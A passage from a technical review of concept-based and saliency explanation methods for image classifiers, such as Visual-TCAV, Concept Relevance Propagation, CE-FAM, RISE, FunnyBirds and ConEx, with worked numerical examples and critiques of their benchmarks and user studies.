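Visual-TCAV adds the class score in a second stage. It first scales the heat map from 0 to 1, using limits from the example images. For each example, it computes the contraharmonic mean of the heat map, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean gives more weight to high values, so for 5, 2, 0 and 0 it is 29/7, or about 4.1, while the ordinary mean is 1.75. The upper limit is the median of these means over images with the concept, and the lower limit is the median over images without it. With limits of 4 and 1, the values 5, 2, 0 and 0 become 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.

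The method then measures how much each activation adds to the class score, using integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}^k_{ij} = A^k_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c(\alpha A)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

This method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. De Santis and colleagues used 300 steps. Averaging solves the problem with the function $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ from the background section, where the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero although the whole output depends on $x$. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by $x = 2$ gives 1, the full output.

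Visual-TCAV discards negative attributions and rescales the rest. They add up to 1 for the class whose score rises most from the all-zero starting point, and to proportionally less for other classes. Finally, it combines them with the heat map and the concept's weights:

$$a = \sum_{i,j} \hat{M}_{ij} \sum_k \hat{v}_k\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}{}^k_{ij}$$

The hats mark rescaled values. Rescaling the concept's weights sets negative ones to zero and divides the rest by the largest, so (2, −1) becomes (1, 0). In the example, the "bedroom" score is 3 + 2 = 5, and the four positions of map 1 have attributions of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The attribution of "bed" to "bedroom" is 1 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.1, or about 0.33, and its attribution to "corridor" is 0.

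The 0.33 does not measure what share of the score would disappear if the bed were removed. If map 1 also responds to blankets, the same activations can count toward "blanket" too, so De Santis and colleagues warn against adding attributions across concepts. Dropping the negative values also hides concepts that count against a class.

The method was tested on small networks that classified images as cucumbers, taxis or zebras. Some training images carried a tag, a letter in a coloured square, with C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras. Each of five networks was trained with a different share of its images tagged: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each then classified 200 wrongly tagged images per class, such as cucumbers with a T. Accuracy on these images showed whether a network relied on the object (high accuracy) or the tag (low accuracy).

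As the share of tagged training images grew, the networks increasingly mistook cucumbers tagged with a T for taxis. The attributions for "cucumber" and for the T tag closely followed this change. TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags, because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities. The comparison is good evidence that using the sizes of the sensitivities helps, though a planted tag is much simpler than the concepts in a bedroom image.

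The network trained only on tagged images didn't use the Z and labelled any image without a C or a T as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z an attribution of nearly zero. But it couldn't show the reason for the "zebra" answers, because a heat map can't highlight a missing tag.

In another comparison, the language model GPT-5 had to judge from an explanation whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right for 98.33% of the explanations from Visual-TCAV, 71.67% from Grad-CAM and 65.83% from integrated gradients on pixels. But Visual-TCAV's explanations gave each of the two concepts its own attribution, so GPT-5 could pick the larger one. The result also doesn't show how well people would do at this task.

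### Relevance through chosen channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from the class score and needs no concept vector. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted LRP, which shares out the class score layer by layer, so that only chosen channels pass their share on:

$$R_j = \sum_k m_k\, \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

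This is LRP's basic rule with one new factor, $m_k$, which is 1 for units in the chosen channels and 0 for the other units in that layer. In layers with no chosen channels, $m_k$ is 1 for every unit.

Suppose the "bedroom" score is 10, and three channels in the last convolutional layer receive relevance of 7, 4 and −1. Propagating only the first channel's relevance back to the input produces a heat map whose pixels add up to 7, apart from what the bias terms absorb. The heat maps for all three channels add up to the ordinary LRP map. CRP blocks relevance only during the backward pass, so the activations and the class score stay the same. The 7 is therefore the part of the score attributed to the channel, and removing the channel could change the score by a different amount.

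To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues look at the images in which it received the most relevance for a class. Researchers usually choose the images that activate it most, but in some of these the activation may have hardly affected the output.

A filter's activation and relevance can differ widely. Four filters in a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons or keys, and their activation maps for a photograph of a remote control were similar, so a presence heat map would barely distinguish them. But for the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons mostly received positive relevance, the filter for keyboard keys received negative relevance, and the fourth received none. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

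Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, tested whether relevance is a better indicator than activation of which channels a network uses. They extended CRP to networks that outline or locate objects, then set channels to zero one after another and measured the change in the output. In a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, zeroing the most relevant channels first lowered the score much faster than zeroing the most active ones first. This is to be expected because a street scene contains many objects, and the most active channels may respond to objects other than the one being explained. In one photograph of a horse jumping a hurdle, a "vertical bar" channel that responded to the hurdle contributed to the network's outline of the horse.

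Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from an explanation that a network relied on a black border around the image. Twenty-five people used each method. With CRP, they recognised 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of the cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. CRP clearly worked better for this task, but participants using it still wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. Participants also rated CRP's explanations as the least clear.

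### Whether one channel can stand for one concept

CRP's formula selects channels, but its explanations use names such as "black eyes" and "dots". Achtibat and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that each channel encodes exactly one concept, though they say elsewhere that sets of filters generally encode concepts. Dreyer and colleagues also treat every channel as a concept, to make explanations as fine-grained as possible, and say the method could be extended to directions that combine channels.

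One of Achtibat and colleagues' examples contradicts the assumption. In their network, filter 361 detected watermarks in photographs of safes, mops, can openers and other objects. The same filter detected whiskers in photographs of pumas and threads in photographs of spider webs. These may all count as thin white strokes, but a person who named the filter "watermark" would misread its relevance for a puma. Choosing the example images separately for each class reduces this problem, because the examples for "puma" then show whiskers. It doesn't help when a photograph of a puma also contains a watermark, because the filter's relevance then combines the two.

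Choosing a set of channels only partly solves the opposite case, where several channels encode one concept. A set can include the headboard and pillow maps, but it can't subtract a sofa map the way Net2Vec's weights can. CRP can therefore divide the class score among channels whatever they encode, but calling a channel a concept requires separate evidence that it responds to little else and that other channels don't encode the same thing.

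Zeroing channels can provide some of this evidence. Achtibat and colleagues took one watermarked photograph of a safe and zeroed the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark's region. The filters helped the prediction but weren't decisive, so the network could also recognise the safe by other features.

### A separate predictor for concepts

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, avoid both the choice of single channels and the collection of example images. Their method learns concepts from CLIP, the model that matches images with text, in five steps:

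1. It averages every feature map in several layers of the classifier and joins the averages into one long vector $z$.
2. A small extra network $h$ learns to turn this vector into CLIP's own description of the image, which is also a vector. The classifier doesn't change.
3. The score for a concept $t$, such as "fish", is the dot product $S^t = h(z) \cdot E(t)$, where $E(t)$ is CLIP's vector for the text.
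4. For each layer, the gradients of $S^t$ give one weight per feature map, and the weighted sum becomes a heat map, as in Grad-CAM.
5. To choose between the layers, the method ranks each layer's channels by weight times average activation. It replaces the top channels (for example, 20) one by one with the average over all channels in the layer. The layer where this lowers the concept score most supplies the heat map.

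Suppose the score for "fish" starts at 0.30. Replacing two channels in the last layer lowers it to 0.20 and then 0.10, but replacing two in an early layer lowers it only to 0.28 and then 0.27. The method therefore uses the last layer's heat map.

So far, the method measures only a concept's presence. The gradients pass through the extra network, which the classifier doesn't use, so a concept could have a clear heat map and no effect on the class. To measure a concept's contribution, Kuroki and Yamasaki repeat the replacement and record how far the class probability falls, instead of how far the concept score falls. This intervenes on the classifier itself. But as with any masking of channels, part of the fall may come from other concepts that the same channels encode, such as "water".

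The heat maps were tested against annotation masks from Broden with a measure called normalised region accuracy:

$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

The AUC here is the area under the curve of IoU over many brightness thresholds. A random region scores 0 and a perfect region scores 1, however large the concept is. Xie and colleagues' recognition score lacked this kind of baseline.

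The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.5 in ResNet-50. The other two methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, also use CLIP but match each concept with single channels.

| Concepts and choice of heat map | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, best of four | 43.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| Colours, best of four | 11.4% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| All types, best of four | 24.7% | 19.9% | 11.4% |
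| All types, top-ranked only | 14.9% | 10.5% | 4.8% |

Combining channels improved the results for objects, but a single channel did better for colours. The first three rows overstate how well every method performed, because the annotation mask was used to choose which of four candidates to count. A new photograph has no such mask, so a user must take the top-ranked heat map, which passed in only about 15% of cases. Performance was far better on ImageNet photographs with masks for whole objects, where CE-FAM scored 74.4% against 66.2% and 67.4%.

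Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the contributions, and illustrate them with single images. In one, ResNet-50 classified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow patches of the photograph corrected the classification. This result supports the explanation for this image, but one successful example can't show how often the contributions are right.

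### Presence and contribution in a deepfake detector

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) makes a larger comparison of presence and contribution in a single convolutional network, Xception, trained to separate real faces from four kinds of manipulated face. It describes one of the network's late layers with 16 concepts. Each concept has a direction $w$ and a threshold $b$ for detecting it, and a second direction for adding or removing the concept.

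A concept counts as present at a position with activations $x$ if $w \cdot x - b > 0$. Marking these positions and enlarging the grid gives a presence map. The contribution map compares the real activations with an artificial version in which every concept is exactly at its threshold. It divides the difference in class score between the two among the concepts and positions.

For each of four concepts, the table shows how often it was present in test images and how sensitive the network was to it. A positive sensitivity means that more of the concept tends to favour the class. DeepFakes is one of the four kinds of manipulation.

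| Concept | Present in real faces | Present in DeepFakes | Sensitivity of "real" | Sensitivity of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| c0 (skin) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.73 | −0.29 |
| c3 (mouth) | 13.0% | 81.7% | −0.38 | 0.97 |
| c7 (nose and mouth) | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.99 | −0.43 |

Concepts c6 and c0 were both present in every image, but the network was almost insensitive to c6 and clearly sensitive to c0. Vanian and colleagues conclude that c6 and three other concepts are present without serving as evidence for either class.

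The concepts' names are less certain than the numerical results. The highest IoU between any concept's presence map and a part of the face or background was only 0.30, for c4 and hair, yet the researchers named c4 "fake-forehead". The best match for c3 was the lower lip, at 0.07. The researchers also used the most strongly activated images to choose names, which may justify some of the names.

To test whether the concepts affect the network's answer, the researchers replaced one image's concept values with another's. The answer then matched the second image in 87.34% of cases, which suggests that the 16 concepts together hold most of what the network uses. Because the swap changes all the concepts at once, it can't confirm that any single one contributes. Adding or removing selected concepts also corrected 99.8% of misclassified images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers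 chose concepts to which the network was highly sensitive, and a large enough change to such concepts should flip most answers.

### Whether a position describes the pixels beneath it

Stretching a late feature map over a photograph assumes that each position in the map describes the pixels directly beneath it. But AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 163 pixels, so a nightstand could cause a bright spot about 80 pixels away, more than a third of the photograph's width. Zhou and colleagues measured a receptive field of 72 pixels after the final pooling step, which suggests a typical limit of about 36 pixels in each direction, still enough to move the spot from a nightstand to a bed.

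Enlarging the grid makes the result look more precise than it is. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 7 × 7 grid has one position for every 32 pixels of width. If two neighbouring positions have values of 0 and 1, the software fills the gap with values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which the network never computed. So the smooth edge of the blob contains no information about the outline of the bed.

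In Birchfield's experiment with the white square, Grad-CAM's map was often misplaced, peaking in the corner where the square was missing. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, measured misplacement for named concepts in bird photographs. They used concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then derive the class from them. Without further constraints, the map for a concept such as throat colour could be active outside the throat.

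Their remedy finds the strongest position in each concept's map and multiplies the other positions by a factor that falls with distance $d$:

$$m = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With $\sigma$ = 1, the factor is 0.61 one position from the peak and 0.14 two positions from it. During training, $\sigma$ shrinks, and an extra penalty helps concentrate the concept's activity near the peak. The error relative to the marked positions of body parts fell from 6.892 to 0.959. Accuracy was 76.1%, close to the 76.7% of an ordinary ResNet.

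The error compares the whole map with a version that keeps only the activity near the correct body part, so a diffuse map has a high error even if its peak is in the right place. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training the maps to be compact. A compact map also doesn't prove that the activity depends on the pixels beneath it, because the receptive field is as wide as before. Wan and colleagues' method changes the training, so it can't correct the heat maps of an existing classifier.

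Visual-TCAV and CE-FAM can use earlier layers, which have finer grids and smaller receptive fields. Earlier layers work for textures and simple parts, but De Santis and colleagues found that they didn't recognise "car" well. For objects, one often has to choose between a layer that encodes the concept and a layer that locates it precisely.

CRP avoids enlargement by tracing relevance through every layer to the pixels. Its heat maps are much sharper, but the sharp detail can come from the photograph itself, as it did with deconvolution. Dreyer and colleagues used several LRP rules, including the variant that passes down only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues had found that this variant gives nearly the same map for different classes, and it might also give similar maps for different channels.

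Masking can also test whether a heat map marks the right place. Suppose the map for "bed" is bright at one position. If covering the pixels beneath that position lowers its activation less than covering an equally large patch nearby does, the heat map marks the wrong place.

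## Concept attributions compared with pixel-level saliency

*Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from breast cancer diagnosis of questions about a classifier that don't concern location in the image. A doctor may want to know how the network's output would change if the cell nuclei were larger or their texture less regular. A saliency map can mark the nuclei, but it can't separate the effect of their size from that of their texture.

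Concept attribution can separate size from texture, provided someone has chosen both as concepts to test. Graziani and colleagues measure the nuclei in a small set of example images, about 30 or more. They then fit a vector whose dot product with the averaged feature maps predicts the measurement. A small step along this regression concept vector represents slightly larger nuclei, and the gradient gives the effect on the output, as in TCAV. They present the method as a complement to saliency maps, which explain one image at a time.

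### Saliency summed by concept

With annotation masks, one can turn a saliency map into numbers for concepts. The share of concept $c$ is the saliency inside its mask divided by the total:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mask}_c} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

If the saliency values for "bedroom" add up to 6 on the bed, 3 on the wall and 1 on the lamp, the bed has 60% of the saliency, the wall 30% and the lamp 10%.

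These percentages make sense only if the map has no negative values. With −4 on the wall instead of 3, the total would be 3 and the bed's share would be 200%. Overlapping masks also distort the percentages, because a pillow on the bed would count twice. Large regions also collect more saliency because they have more pixels. If the wall fills 60% of the photograph and the lamp 2%, the lamp has ten times as much saliency per pixel, although its share is only a third of the wall's.

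Even a correct share doesn't show which property of the bed matters. Suppose two feature maps have identical activations in this photograph, each totaling 6 on the bed, 3 on the wall and 1 on the lamp. One map responds mainly to the bed's shape and the other to the texture of the sheet. Network A gives the shape map a weight of 1 in the "bedroom" score and the texture map a weight of 0, while network B does the reverse.

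Grad-CAM produces the same heat map for both networks, so the bed gets 60% in each. A concept vector for the sheet's texture, (0, 1), distinguishes them, because the score's sensitivity along it is 0 in network A and 1 in network B. A photograph of the same sheet on a sofa could also distinguish them, because network B would still tend to predict "bedroom" and network A would not.

When a network predicts concepts before the class, one can divide the class score directly among the concepts. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) uses LRP to do this for networks that predict 112 properties of a bird. For one photograph of a Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed, including white upperparts (6.04% of the relevance), yellow as the main colour (5.83%) and a multicoloured tail (5.39%).

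When Furby and colleagues traced single concepts back to the photograph's pixels, the relevance generally covered the whole bird, whichever part the concept referred to. The brightest point was on average about 100 pixels from the correct part, in images 299 pixels wide. Adding up the saliency inside a mask of the tail would therefore have been a poor measure of what the network's tail concept contributed.

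### Cues that nobody has named

A great advantage of saliency maps is that they need no list of concepts and no annotations. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a network mistakenly found a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the saliency map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. The network had recognised only the white ones as sheep, perhaps because its training data included few black ones. Someone listing concepts for "cow" would probably choose horns and udders, and be unlikely to think of a black sheep.

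Their method, RISE, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the photograph, 8,000 times for a ResNet-50, and records the class probability each time. The importance of a pixel is the average probability over the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $I \odot M$ is the masked photograph and $f$ is the probability of the class. If the probability of "cow" averages 0.4 when the black sheep is visible and 0.2 when a patch of grass is visible, the sheep gets the higher value.

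Petsiuk and colleagues also argue against judging a saliency map by how well it matches an object's outline. A network may classify a photograph as a car partly because of the road. A map that marks the road is then correct, but it would score lower against the annotation mask for "car". Similarly, a list of concepts that includes wheels and doors but no road would miss the road's contribution to the classification.

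A viewer looking at a saliency map still has to infer that the sheep's colour was the problem and not its pose. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) object in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* that heat maps show where a network responds to something but not what it responds to.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing saliency maps without relying on human judgement. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. For the insertion score, it starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting probability curve, which is approximately the average probability over the steps. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

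The table shows deletion for a made-up photograph with four regions and an original "bedroom" probability of 0.80.

| Order of removal | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, lamp, wall, floor | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Floor, wall, lamp, bed | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The map behind the first row does better because it ranks the bed first. Only the order matters in these tests. A map with 6 on the bed, 3 on the wall and 1 on the lamp gets the same scores as one with 100, 2 and 1, so neither score can show that 60% is the right share for the bed.

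Both tests also have the usual problems of masking. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. For insertion, they therefore used a blurred background, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replaced the pixels with a constant value, because a good network can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

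Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, point out that the deletion score favours maps that sharply pick out the key region, since the probability then drops quickly. The insertion score favours more spread-out maps, which add helpful secondary detail to the empty background. Novello et al. prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph.

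A high-scoring map may also fail to explain why the network preferred one class to a similar one. Suppose covering the bed lowers "bedroom" from 0.50 to 0.30 and "hotel room" from 0.30 to 0.10. The drop for "bedroom" counts in favour of a map that highlights the bed, but the gap between the two classes is still 0.20. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the standard tests for this reason and proposes measures based on the gap instead.

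Explanations can also score well because the network was trained to produce ones that do. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) includes versions of the insertion and deletion scores in the training objective, which rewards a network for explanations that do well on them.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unnatural masks by using computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Each part comes in several versions, which allow 2,592 combinations, and the dataset uses 50 of these as species. To remove a beak, the software renders the scene again without it, so no black patch appears.

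The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network learns to classify them. If a bird without a beak could belong to two species, its label gives both equal probability. The test set has 500 images.

The benchmark converts each explanation into a score for each part. For a saliency map, this is the sum of the values inside the part, the same calculation as for the bed, wall and lamp. It then grades the explanation in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

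- **Completeness** measures whether the explanation marks the parts that the network needs. The prediction should stay the same if only the marked parts remain, and change if they disappear. A separate component lowers the score for marking parts that don't matter.
- **Correctness** compares the ranking of the five parts with how much the class score falls when each part is removed on its own.
- **Contrastivity** uses maps for two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should give more weight to the parts that belong to it.

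Correctness is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation averaged over the test images. Suppose removing the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail lowers the class score by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. A map that gives these parts scores of 4, 5, 3, 2 and 1 swaps the first two ranks, so its rank correlation with the score drops is 0.9 and its correctness is 0.95. Random rankings have an average correctness of 0.5.

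Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found that all of them were weak on correctness. The methods often found the important areas but couldn't reliably rank them. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another.

The true importances in this benchmark are a simplification, because they come from removing one part at a time. As with the bed and the pillows, a part can seem unimportant when another part is enough to give the same answer. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation, since there may be no single correct way to convert each type into part scores.

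### How ConEx combines concepts with saliency

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, merge concept attributions into a saliency map and test the result against other saliency maps. The method has six steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o proposes visible features for each class. For a golden retriever, its list included floppy ears, a thick tail and a black nose.
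2. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text describes, looks for each feature in the images of the class. ConEx keeps features that appear in at least 15% of them and pass a 20% threshold for how well the concepts cover the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
3. For each concept, the method runs 100 outlined segments through the classifier, along with 100 segments of other concepts. It uses layer masking, so that the rest of the image has little influence. The difference between the two average activations is the concept vector.
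4. The concept vector's weights, averaged over positions, give a heat map of the concept's presence, much as in Visual-TCAV.
5. The method multiplies this heat map by the LRP relevance of the feature maps that have positive weights for the concept.
6. It covers the concept's region with zeros, measures the normalised drop in the class probability, and uses this drop as the concept's weight in the final map.

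Steps 5 and 6 amount to the formula

$$F_{ij} = \sum_q d_q\, M^q_{ij} \sum_k \max(0, v^q_k)\, R^k_{ij}$$

For concept $q$, $M^q_{ij}$ is its presence at position $(i,j)$, $v^q_k$ is its weight for feature map $k$, and $d_q$ is the normalised drop. LRP assigns relevance $R^k_{ij}$ to feature map $k$ at that position.

Suppose the presence of "bed" at one position is 0.5, its vector is (2, −1), and the two feature maps have relevances of 0.3 and 0.4. The negative entry in the vector is set to 0, so before weighting, the bed's value there is 0.5 × (2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.4) = 0.3. If covering the bed lowers the probability of "bedroom" from 0.80 to 0.60, the relative drop is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the bed adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the final map at this position.

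Multiplication is a sensible way to combine presence with contribution, because it highlights a location only if the concept is present there and the feature maps that encode it are relevant to the class. However, it also makes the map zero wherever none of the listed concepts is present, even if the network uses information from that location.

### ConEx against saliency methods

The table shows percentage scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. IIA (Iterated Integrated Attributions) extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network. Score-CAM uses feature maps as masks and weights them by their effect on the class score.

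| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.03 | 15.48 |
| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 11.97 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |

ConEx beat IIA, the best saliency method, by about one percentage point on each test. It also came first on two other datasets and in two other convolutional networks, by about 0.4 to 1.4 points. These leads are small and have no error ranges, so any one of them would mean little by itself, but ConEx led in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Elisha and colleagues also report that the ranking was the same whether they replaced pixels with black, noise or blur.

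Such rankings can change between studies. In Petsiuk and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, also with a ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both insertion (72.67 against 67.66) and deletion (10.76 against 12.32). In the ConEx study, it did worse on both. The absolute scores aren't comparable between the studies, but a reversal between two of the best-known methods suggests that the exact set-up can matter more than a one-point difference.

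A further test replaced LRP in step 5 with other saliency methods. Adding the concept steps to Grad-CAM raised its insertion score from 54.92 to 58.68, while adding them to IIA raised its score only from 58.39 to 58.96. The concept steps therefore helped the weaker method much more. The version with LRP scored 59.21, but there is no score for LRP alone, so one can't tell how much the concepts contributed.

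The deletion test also resembles a step in ConEx. ConEx zeroes a concept's region, measures how far the class probability falls, and weights the region accordingly. The deletion test zeroes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the same probability falls. This similarity gives ConEx an advantage over Grad-CAM, which uses only gradients and activations. The weighting step is legitimate, since removing a region does measure an effect on the output, and RISE does something similar. But it makes a good deletion score weaker independent evidence, and no published variant omits the weighting to show how much it contributes.

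The two scores also don't depend on the names of the concepts. If someone swapped the labels "beak" and "wing" throughout, the final map would stay the same and ConEx would still score 59.11. Insertion and deletion can therefore support ConEx as a saliency method, but not its claim that the network responds to a beak where the map is labeled "beak".

Elisha and colleagues tested this claim by comparing the concept vectors with new segments of the same concept. The average cosine similarity in ResNet-50 was 0.68, against 0.56 for the best of three earlier concept methods. They processed the new segments the same way as the segments used to produce ConEx's vectors, which may have favoured ConEx.

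The FunnyBirds results come from a ResNet-50 that the benchmark provides. AblationCAM, one of the methods in the table, weights each feature map by the effect of removing it.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| AblationCAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
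| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx again came first on every measure. But its correctness of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28, so even the best method ranked the five parts poorly. ConEx was much better at showing which parts belong to which species.

In this test, ConEx used the benchmark's five parts as its concepts instead of concepts proposed by GPT-4o. ConEx was therefore given the parts used for scoring in advance, while the saliency methods had no information about parts. This advantage is realistic because a person who explains a bird classifier usually knows what a beak is. But the result doesn't show how well ConEx would do if it had to find the right concepts itself.

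### Studies with people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a saliency map which of two concepts matters more to a network. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a written caption in each image. The captions were always right in some training sets and unreliable in others. They determined whether a network depended on the captions by removing them from the test images.

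Fifty online workers looked at maps from two saliency methods and rated the importance of the caption and of the rest of the image. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The workers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is good evidence that saliency maps can mislead people about concepts, but it doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV explanations, because the workers didn't see any.

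Colin and colleagues tested saliency methods on a harder task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), with 1,150 participants. Participants studied images together with a network's predictions and explanations, then had to predict the network's answers for new images. The idea is that people who understand how a network decides should be able to predict its decisions, including its mistakes.

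Fel and colleagues (2023) used the same task to compare saliency methods with two concept methods, ACE and their own CRAFT. CRAFT needs no list of concepts. It cuts images of a class into crops and describes each crop's activations as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, where neither the patterns nor the weights can have negative values. For example, the activations (4, 2, 3) could be the pattern (2, 1, 0) with weight 2 plus the pattern (0, 0, 3) with weight 1. Each pattern is a concept, and people see the crops in which it has the largest weight.

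CRAFT ranks the concepts by randomly varying their amounts and measuring how much each one, alone and together with others, contributes to the resulting variation in the class score. It also draws a heat map for each concept.

The table gives each method's utility, which is the average accuracy of participants who saw its explanations divided by that of participants who saw none. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

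| Task | Best saliency method | ACE | CRAFT without heat maps | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (biased network) | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Kinds of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was clearly the most helpful method for huskies and wolves. Participants who saw its explanations predicted 94.5% of the answers correctly on average, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT beat the best saliency method by only about one percentage point.

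The fox task tested whether people could understand complex failures. No method helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. ACE also did worse than the best saliency method in all three tasks, so using concepts doesn't guarantee a helpful explanation. The heat maps made a clear difference in the husky and wolf task, where they raised CRAFT's utility from 1.38 to 1.53. At least for that task, people benefited from knowing both what the network responded to and where.

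In Achtibat and colleagues' study of black borders, the concept method, CRP, also did better than Grad-CAM, although people found its explanations less clear. Both studies come from the researchers who developed the winning method.

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with two other concept methods, ACE and MCD, in a study with 58 participants. In a matching task much like the one in the HU-MCD study, participants were right 72.13% of the time with ConEx, 58.47% with ACE and 34.32% with MCD. They considered 70.48% of ConEx's concepts recognisable, compared with 49.51% for ACE and 62.28% for MCD. Because no participant saw an ordinary saliency map, the study doesn't show whether concepts are more helpful than saliency.

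### The limits of a concept list

A concept method that starts from a list can attribute a prediction only to concepts on that list. If a network recognises bedrooms by the carpet, but the list contains only "bed", "lamp" and "wall", the method may wrongly attribute the prediction to one of these. Graziani and colleagues accept that nobody can test every possible concept. They suggest starting with general properties, such as texture, and adding others in consultation with experts.

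Ramaswamy and colleagues raised three further objections in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). The first is that explanations depend on the probe dataset (the labelled images that supply the concepts), because different datasets can give quite different vectors for the same concept. They concluded that the probe images should resemble the network's training images. ConEx largely meets this requirement because it cuts its examples from images of the classes it explains. It is still vulnerable to errors in the automatic outlines, which Elisha and colleagues list as a limitation.

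The second objection is that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms almost perfectly, but even the best classifier on its activations often fails to detect pillows, then pillows are unlikely to be the main reason it answers "bedroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. Kim and colleagues' check on held-out images can identify which concepts to discard.

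Finally, they found in studies with people that explanations become much less useful with more than about 32 concepts, although some methods use hundreds. The 38 concepts behind a single Baltimore oriole would exceed this limit, but it hardly affects ConEx, which averages fewer than four concepts per class on ImageNet. A short list is easier to read but leaves out more. When Elisha and colleagues made their filter stricter, leaving about 1,000 concepts in total, both scores worsened, with insertion falling to 57.41 and deletion rising to 10.59. Looser thresholds also made both scores worse, because they let in unreliable concepts.

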